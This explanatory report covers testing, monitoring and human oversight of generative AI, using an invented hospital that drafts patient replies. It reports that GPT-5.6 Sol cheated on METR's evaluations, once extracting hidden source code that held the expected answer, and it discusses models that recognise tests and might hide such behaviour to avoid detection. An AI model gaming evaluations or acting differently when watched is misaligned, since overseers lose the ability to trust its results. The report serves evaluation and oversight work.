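# Operational Controls and Human Oversight for Generative AI Under Uncertainty

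## What is uncertain about a generative system, and which controls are there?

A generative system, such as a chatbot, is a product built on a model that produces open-ended output: text, computer code, images, or actions such as booking an appointment. Besides the model, the system includes written instructions that steer the model (prompts), databases and software that the model can reach (tools), and filters that screen inputs and outputs. Most text systems run on a large language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Nobody lists the possible answers beforehand, so an organisation that uses such a system accepts outputs it has never seen.

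A generative system usually involves two organisations. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes these terms from the European Union's AI Act. Deployment means putting the system into real use, for some or all of its intended users.

In a hypothetical example with assumed figures, a hospital network (the deployer) uses a generative system to draft 10,000 replies a day to patients' messages. Audits of sampled drafts suggest that 2% of drafts, or 200 a day, contain an error that matters, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning. Nobody knows what share of drafts contain an error bad enough to cause severe harm. If it were one in 100,000, the system would write one such draft every ten days on average, but an audit of 1,000 drafts would have only about a 1% chance of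 including any.

### Four sources of uncertainty

A patient who sends the same question twice may get two different drafts. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, separate an intended cause of this from an unintended one. The intended cause is sampling. At each step the model gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the system draws the next token at random with probability

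P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all candidates and T, the temperature, sets how much chance enters. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token comes up 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero it comes up every time. The unintended cause lies in the computation: the provider's servers process each request in a batch with other people's requests, on whichever machine is free, and the scores shift slightly from run to run.

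Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that identical prompts at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and in about 9% with llama3.1-8b, a small model from Meta. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that long answers are more likely to differ between runs than short ones, because each additional token is another chance for two runs to diverge.

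Different wording does not always mean different quality, though. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three runs. The success rate stayed near 96% in each run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. The hospital could likewise see steady average quality over 10,000 drafts, while the quality of any one patient's draft depends a good deal on chance.

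Patients' messages are also uncertain, because patients can write anything in any tone, and a test set holds only the messages that somebody thought of. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tone alone. They gave five language models clinical cases and asked three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original wording. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 91.7% right, slightly more than individual clinicians at 90.5%. When the researchers reworded the cases in a more emotional or colloquial tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell by 15.91 points.

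The rewording may have changed the medical content as well as the tone, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewording, which also included changes to the patient's gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while clinicians gained 0.8. The clinicians' steadiness is partly an artefact of how the cases were selected, but the models' losses are harder to dismiss. All five models are old by now, and one of them, GPT-4o, wrote the rewordings, so the exact figures will not carry over to a system that a hospital buys today. Even so, a good score on tidy messages is little evidence of how a system will handle untidy ones.

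A third uncertainty is that the system may change over time. Without changing the product name, the provider may replace the model, edit the prompt, adjust a filter, alter the documents that the system retrieves, or route some requests to a cheaper model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked what nine providers disclose about such changes. All nine offer dated version names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name currently points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. These findings come from public documents and ordinary access and cover only disclosure, so a provider that discloses little may also change little.

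To detect changes in deployed models, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a given model) and compared the probabilities of the first token returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none at the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Still, a deployer who relies on one such endpoint for a year should plan for an unannounced change. Users' behavior also changes, as staff learn to trust or distrust the drafts and patients learn which phrasing gets a quick answer. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists such user feedback among the possible sources of drift, alongside the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy.

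The last uncertainty is about the system's effects. A patient who follows bad advice may end up in another hospital's emergency department, while the network's own records would show a reply and no complaint. Auditors who read the draft can catch a wrong dose, but they may miss advice that reads well and fails because of something the patient never mentioned, so the 2% counts only visible errors. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collected reports of similar problems from three workshops and 87 papers. Developers do not learn how organisations use their models unless deployers monitor that use and report it, and activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. The workshops covered what practitioners find hard to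 see, but did not produce an estimate of how much harm goes unseen.

Each uncertainty needs its own kind of evidence. Running one message fifty times measures how much the output varies, but not how the model handles messages left out of the test or how next month's version will behave. Even extensive testing of drafts cannot show what happened to the patient.

### The controls, from first test to investigation

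The table lists the controls in roughly the order an organisation encounters them. Most both measure something and change something, but limits and rollback only make changes, and monitoring by itself only measures.

| Control | What it measures | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | How often the system fails on chosen inputs | Whether the system goes into use, and in what form |
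| Limits on what the system may do | Nothing | The worst available outcome: a system with no link to the prescribing software cannot issue a prescription |
| Filters | Features of one input or output, scored automatically | Whether that item passes, stops or goes to a person |
| Human review | One output, by a person's judgement | That output, before it takes effect |
| Monitoring | Behaviour and effects across many outputs in real use | Nothing, until somebody acts on the result |
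| Staged release | Results among a small share of users | How many people a bad version reaches |
| Rollback | Nothing; it needs a signal from elsewhere | The version in use from that moment on |
| Investigation | What happened in a particular failure, and why | Later designs, rules and tests |

The hospital can use filters and human review to stop an individual flawed draft from reaching a patient. Tests check the whole system before that draft exists, while rollback happens after some patients have already read flawed drafts. Limits apply whether or not anyone notices an error. For example, if the system can write drafts but not send them, someone can check each draft before it goes out.

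Several controls do little on their own. Staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first, protects other users only if someone measures what happens to those first users. Monitoring involves a trade-off because a system with fewer false alarms will, other things equal, take longer to detect a real change in the generative system. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which range from checking whether the system still works as intended to tracking its large-scale effects.

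Rollback means replacing a deployed version with an earlier one. The hospital can restore its own old prompt at any time, but it can restore an old model only while the provider still serves it under a fixed name. Abraham and Bucknall found such fixed versions in the product documentation of five of the nine providers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends treating a provider's update like a new software component. The deployer writes rules that the output must satisfy and tests the new version against them before accepting it. This makes handling the first row of the table routine, which is the right response to a system that keeps changing, provided that the deployer learns of the update in time.

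### Human oversight as monitoring and intervention

Nearly every row of the table involves people, and what they do is usually called "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce risk, in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

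Human oversight requires both monitoring and intervention. To monitor, a person must have the relevant information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would help without unacceptable drawbacks. A nurse who sees the draft but not the patient's medication list lacks information she needs to monitor it, however careful she is. If she spots an error but has no button to stop the reply, she still isn't overseeing the system, because she can't intervene.

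Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers, according to what the overseer looks at and can alter:

- In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. Their example is a radiologist who fixes an error in a generated report on one patient. At the invented hospital it is the nurse who edits a draft.
- In the systemic layer, someone studies many outputs over days or weeks and changes the system or the work around it. The hospital's clinical safety lead might find that nurses keep correcting the same kind of dosing advice, and have the prompt rewritten.
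- In the compliance layer, someone enforces rules and contracts. A compliance officer who reads patients' reports and orders that the model be retrained is acting here.

One person can hold several of these roles. A nurse who corrects a draft and also reports the pattern acts in the first layer and gives information to the second.

The framework also has three increasingly demanding levels of effectiveness. Handover means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. For example, the system declines to draft a reply about chest pain, and a nurse writes it. Error detection means a person recognises wrong output that the system presents as finished, and decides whether to override it. For the hospital, that means finding the 200 among the 10,000. The highest level, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is appropriate reliance on the system, up to the point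 where person and system together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is hard to achieve because reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose they corrected all 200 flawed drafts but, through needless editing, put a new error into 2% of the 9,800 sound ones. That would add 196 errors, leaving the day's total almost unchanged. To show synergy, the hospital would also need to know how often its nurses make errors when they write replies without a draft, which it may never have measured. Without that figure, it can show that review improves on the system alone, but not that nurses and the system together do better than nurses alone.

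The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. They tried it on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. This is some evidence that the framework helps people plan, but nobody has measured whether organisations that use it suffer less harm.

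### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

Discussions of oversight often use different terms, describing a person as "in", "on" or "over" the loop, but writers use these terms inconsistently. Baum and Laux propose distinguishing the first two by what happens if the person does nothing.

A person is in the loop if nothing goes out unless they act. The hospital has this arrangement if no reply leaves until a nurse approves it. A person is on the loop if the output goes out without their action, but they could have stopped or changed it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. A person on the loop may watch live and step in at once, review records later and correct future behaviour, or set bounds in advance and revise them with experience. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read records of students' chats with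 an AI system and give feedback on its answers. These tutors are on the loop and work after the fact, so they can improve later answers but cannot retract what a student has already read.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. An example is a hospital committee that restricts a diagnostic tool to certain groups of patients. Baum and Laux have no separate term and would count the committee as on the loop. The extra term is worth keeping because a committee that sees only aggregate performance cannot intervene in an individual patient's case.

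In their book, Darapaneni and colleagues describe how each position fails. People in the loop start to approve without reading when the volume is high, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other available information shows it to be wrong. People on the loop gradually stop paying attention, and people over the loop find out about problems late. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the positions according to the stakes.

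*Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) found three arrangements across eight organisations: users check the output themselves, people do the core work with the system contributing at fixed points, or the system carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions. Almost all practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having a person in the loop is today's default, and many expected to move to on-the-loop supervision as confidence grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that checking a commercial chatbot's output falls largely to the user, whom the provider warns about possible mistakes and advises to check what matters.

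None of these positions guarantees that anyone is paying attention. A nurse who clicks "approve" 400 times a day without reading is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, since no reply leaves without her click. They accept this but hold that oversight in the legal sense also requires being prepared and able to intervene effectively. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and argue that "human in the loop" now serves mainly to make systems look safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products look clean. That is too harsh on the hospital's approval step, which at least gives the nurse a chance to stop an error. How many of the 200 errors she stops depends on what she can see, how much time she has and how she uses both.

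## What can tests before release show?

Before a nurse sees any drafts, the hospital can run the system on test messages and count the failures. This works well for common errors. If 2% of drafts contain an error that matters, a test of 1,000 drafts will contain about 20 such drafts, and the measured rate will usually fall between 1% and 3%. Severe errors are harder to measure because a test will often contain none, and the hospital must then work out how high the failure rate could still be.

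### The bound from a clean test

Suppose that each test fails with the same probability p and that no test affects another. All n tests then pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A system with a failure rate above the bound would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table assumes the hospital's 10,000 drafts a day.

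| Clean tests | 95% upper bound | Severe errors that the bound still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 30 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every ten days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 every hundred days |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and a good system can still fail the test. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300. To claim 1 in 10,000 with that one failure, the hospital would have needed some 47,000 tests. If it fixes the prompt, it has a new version and the count of clean tests restarts at zero, however tempting it is to strike the failure from the record and keep the earlier results.

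### Repeated prompts and missed failures

Test sets often contain fewer independent tests than their size suggests. Say the hospital reaches 30,000 by taking 3,000 messages and drafting ten replies to each. If a message is easy, the second to tenth clean drafts add little to the first. Statisticians express this overlap as a within-prompt correlation, which is 0 if ten drafts for one message are as informative as drafts for ten different messages, and 1 if they merely repeat each other. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tests is

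30,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 5,450

and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,800. A clean test can't reveal the correlation, since it has no failures to compare, so the hospital has to assume a value or borrow one from a test that did produce failures.

Repeats are still useful for finding messages that cause trouble only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. One of them, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with randomness switched off. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To bound the average failure rate over a day's messages, though, the hospital does better to use its 30,000 drafts on 30,000 different messages.

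The bound also depends on how reliably the grader, human or automated, detects failures. If it misses 20% of severe errors, the measured failure rate is only 80% of the true rate, and the original bound loosens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000. Together, the repeats and the missed failures loosen the bound to about 1 in 1,450. At that rate, there could be up to seven severe errors a day, compared with one under the simple calculation.

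### Inputs and versions outside the test

The bound depends on real messages coming from the same mix as the test messages. Suppose 1% of real messages come from dialysis patients and the test contained none. The system could then pass every test and still fail all of those patients, 100 of them a day. Even a random sample gives a much weaker bound for this group than for messages overall. Among 30,000 randomly chosen messages, about 300 would come from dialysis patients, and 300 tests without a failure only bring the bound on that group's failure rate down to 1%.

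The mix of messages can also change after the test. If the system makes errors in 1% of routine drafts and 6% of drafts about medicines, and a fifth of messages are about medicines, the overall error rate is 2%. If that share doubles to two fifths, the rate rises to 3% with no change in the system. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that average performance is a weak guide in high-stakes work because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. It proposes evaluating a system under the least favourable mix of conditions within a stated range of the expected mix. The proposal is conceptual, and someone still has to choose the range, but a hospital could apply a simple version by recalculating the system's error rate under several plausible mixes.

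Small changes in wording also affect results, as the drop in accuracy on emotional or colloquial messages showed. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to trick the models under test. For one request, the worst of the 25 paraphrases raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Two wordings of the same request can therefore give very different results, but this example is weak evidence of how large the difference typically is, because it is a worst case and harmful requests are an unusual kind of input.

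Tests before release are most informative when they are drawn from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The researchers used these counts to forecast the rate of each kind after release, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts.

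The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, the forecast was 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting, including its tools, and the real one. Changes in what users wrote mattered less. A hospital that replays last year's messages should therefore connect the test system to a realistic copy of its records, since a draft written without the medication list is not a reliable guide to what the system will write in use.

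Even with a perfect test set, the old results do not bound the failure rate after an unannounced change to the model. At the rate of suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, a bound that took months to establish might hold for about a year. Most changes are probably harmless, but the hospital would need new tests to know whether a particular change was.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

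Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered programs such as flight controls, for which the required probability of failure could be as low as one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is

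1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

At ten inputs a second, the requirement permits fewer than three failures in 10^15 inputs. A copy that just met it would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure among them would still take about 114 years on average.

Butler and Finelli then considered ways around this problem, including extrapolating from how much each repair lowers the failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would nearly meet the requirement, but the last of those bugs is so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

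Another proposal was to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Nobody can test for independence at very low failure rates either, because the joint failures are too rare to observe. A hospital makes the same assumption when it multiplies one model's error rate by another's miss rate, so its estimate may also be too low.

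A hospital can generate test drafts of replies much faster than patients send messages, which is an advantage over testing flight software. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that running enough tests can be more practical when a system operates slowly but can be tested quickly. They also warned that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it, as is usually the case with generated text. If a physician needs five minutes to judge a draft (an assumption), 30,000 drafts take 2,500 hours and 3 million take 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

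A clean record also supports only modest predictions. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees n clean tests should put the probability that the next n will also be clean at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. After 30,000 clean drafts, the hospital would have roughly even odds of getting through its next three days without a severe error. It could justify better odds if it had other reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a system that cannot state doses, but much of its confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the tests.

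*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar position in 1993. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels that can be justified scientifically are "relatively modest". Testing is still useful for the hospital, whose requirement is far less strict than one in a billion. Showing 1 in 10,000 by testing is expensive but possible. Showing 1 in a million would require very cheap and very accurate grading, and the whole effort would have to be repeated for every new version.

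### Extrapolating to rarer failures

If severe errors are too rare to count, testers can measure how likely each message is to cause one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a message's elicitation probability, the share of replies to it that would show the unwanted behaviour. A message with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually not trigger the behaviour in a single test, but it is riskier than one at 1 in a million, and testers can measure the difference.

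Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Testers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the theory suggests an approximately straight line:

log(share of messages that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. To forecast the worst of n messages, they set the share to 1/n and read ψ off the line. As an invented example, suppose 1 message in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a severe error, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. On the extended line, the worst of 100,000 messages, ten days' worth at the hospital, has about a 2% chance of drawing one. A test of 1,000 messages with one draft each would probably have shown no severe errors.

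In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the misses were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts understated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

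The method assumes that test messages and real messages come from the same distribution, so it does not account for dialysis patients missing from the test. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue beyond that but have not shown that it does. The forecast depends on ten data points, and a different test set would supply a different ten. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes this reliance on a few points as a general feature of the theory, because only a small part of any sample is informative about the extremes. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues also estimated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword instead of the probability of any harmful answer, because estimating the latter by repeated sampling would have taken too much computation.

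Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model misbehaves. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each bad answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate for the original is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no harmful answers in 500. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy.

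They also used their estimates to predict the worst case among messages they had held back, and the predictions matched well. But the test was easy, because they split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so paraphrases of the same request almost certainly fell on both sides of the split. The method also requires access to the model's internal weights, which a hospital that rents a commercial model does not have, and every mistake the automated judge makes carries over into the results.

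Later work loosens some of these limits. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that estimates the probability of a failure under a stated distribution of prompts and needs no access to the model's weights. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. A hospital could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to test more thoroughly. It would be unwise to treat the forecast as equivalent to 3 million clean tests, because it is reliable only if the pattern among observed risks continues in cases nobody has tested.

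### Does the score measure the right thing?

More tests reduce random error, but they don't correct a scoring rule that counts the wrong thing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

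| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved it honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. The test results can't show which assumption is right, because the model never made an honest attempt. Leaving out the cheated tasks removed data on several of the longest and most informative ones. The highest value is also far outside the range the test covers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. METR calls none of the three values robust, and instead relied on other benchmark scores from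 OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

The hospital could face a similar choice about how to count evasive drafts. Suppose that of 1,000 test drafts, 20 contain wrong information and 150 avoid the question by telling the patient to call the clinic. The failure rate is 2% if evasive drafts count as sound, 17% if they count as failures and 2.4% if the hospital leaves them out. The hospital should choose the rule based on what patients need from a reply, and do so before it sees the results.

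A test can also give wrong results because its grading is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, with automated checks that decide whether a model's fix works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024, and developers widely used it to report progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was a check so narrow that it rejected correct fixes. One check required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

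The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with, not the whole set, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model working only from the descriptions could therefore score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Part of that score may have come from memory, since every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Because flawed checks lower the score while memorised answers raise it, nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised others to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

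The hospital can guard against both problems fairly easily. It can write test cases from its own records and keep them private, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. It can also have a second clinician review a sample of the drafts the grader rejected, to check whether they fall short of good care or only differ from one physician's preferred wording.

### When models recognise a test

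A clean test result supports a claim about real use only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. Models sometimes infer that they are being tests' subjects and may then behave differently. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Williams and colleagues found that models recognised traditional evaluations as tests far more often than they suspected that real conversations were tests. When evaluations used replayed conversations, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use.

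If a model can tell when it is being tested, far fewer of the tests may show how it would behave in real use. Suppose the model recognises 90% of the hospital's 30,000 test messages and makes no severe error on those, whatever it would do with a real patient. Only the other 3,000 are then evidence about real use, and the bound on the rate of severe errors rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In practice the hospital would not know what share the model had recognised. A developer can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

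How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A wrong dose that results from missing knowledge will appear in the test whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested, so the ordinary bound is probably close to correct for most of the hospital's errors. Recognition is a greater concern with behaviour that a model could hold back during a test, such as cheating or concealing what it has done. GPT-5.6 Sol did both fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR adds that it could become more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell that apart from a real improvement, and they do not usually get such access in tests before release.

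## What can automated filters and monitors catch?

Once the hospital starts sending replies, it can check real drafts as well as test ones. Filters act on one draft at a time and monitors track many, but both use mostly the same components.

### The parts of a running monitor

Monitoring relies on a log that records each message, the draft, any documents the system retrieved, and the model and prompt versions. If the log leaves out the versions, the hospital can't connect a jump in errors to the update that caused it.

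Rule checks are fixed conditions that ordinary software can test, such as whether a stated dose lies within the pharmacy's permitted range. They are predictable and take little computing power, but they catch only problems that somebody thought of. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant whose new versions had to pass a set of automated checks. One rule required answers based on retrieved material to cite a source. In 38 test runs, the checks rejected two versions, both because of this rule. The rule only tests whether a citation is present, so an answer can pass even if the source doesn't support it.

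A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score a draft, for instance by how likely it is to contain unsafe advice. It can catch errors whose wording no rule anticipated, as long as they resemble the examples. A model judge is a general language model that assesses the draft against written criteria and returns a verdict. The hospital can change the criteria by editing a prompt, but it has to compare the verdicts with clinicians' to find out how accurate they are.

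In a sampled audit, clinicians read a random selection of drafts in full. Because the selection is random, they can estimate the overall error rate, including errors that every automated check misses. User reports can reveal problems nobody was looking for, but not the overall error rate. In Rao and colleagues' workshops, one participant expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to respond.

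An alert threshold turns a score into an action. To pass Maiorano's gate, a version had to cite a source in at least 80% of the relevant answers. The gate rejected versions that scored below 56%, and a person decided on any in between. The two rejected versions scored 50%.

### NIST's six categories and the gaps

Rao and colleagues' six categories of monitoring cover much more than flawed drafts. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

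| Category | What it asks | Hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of audited drafts with an error |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Delays and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | How often nurses edit drafts |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to extract another patient's data |
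| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and directives? | Retention of patient messages |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of patients stop seeking care |

The researchers drafted the categories from 23 papers and also consulted three language models. They revised the draft at workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. These counts add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250. The sessions weren't recorded, so two reviewers used notes to sort the participants' statements by theme. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean the subject is understudied.

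Several of the gaps they found would affect the hospital directly. There is little agreed guidance on what baseline to use or how far a measure should move before someone acts. Correct answers to compare with the output are often late, expensive or unavailable, so the hospital can't measure its error rate without paying clinicians to read drafts. Logs are often scattered across systems, so the message might be in one, the nurse's edit in another and the prescription in a third. Participants also said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had flagged something unusual.

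### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that the hospital's filter has a 90% catch rate, so it flags 90% of flawed drafts, and a 5% false alarm rate, so it also flags 5% of sound ones. Both figures are assumptions. Of the day's 10,000 drafts, 200 are flawed and the filter flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound drafts. That makes 670 flagged drafts, of which 27% are in fact flawed. This last figure is the filter's precision, and in general

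precision = c × p / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

where c is the catch rate, f the false alarm rate and p the share of drafts that are flawed. Precision is low here because sound drafts outnumber flawed ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of the sound drafts is still a large number.

The problem gets worse as errors get rarer. If one draft in 10,000 were severely harmful, the same filter would produce about one true alarm a day among 500 false ones. For half of its alarms to be true, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 sound drafts, without lowering its catch rate. The filter may still be worth running because it narrows the search from 10,000 drafts to about 500, but a flag alone is weak evidence that a draft is severely harmful.

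### What moving the threshold trades away

The hospital decides how high a classifier's score must be before the filter flags a draft. The table shows four possible thresholds for one filter, assuming that the scores of sound and flawed drafts follow separate bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 90% and 5% used above.

| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Flagged a day | Flawed drafts missed | Precision |
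| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 43% | 97 | 113 | 90% |
| 1% | 73% | 243 | 55 | 60% |
| 5% | 90% | 670 | 20 | 27% |
| 20% | 98% | 2,156 | 4 | 9% |

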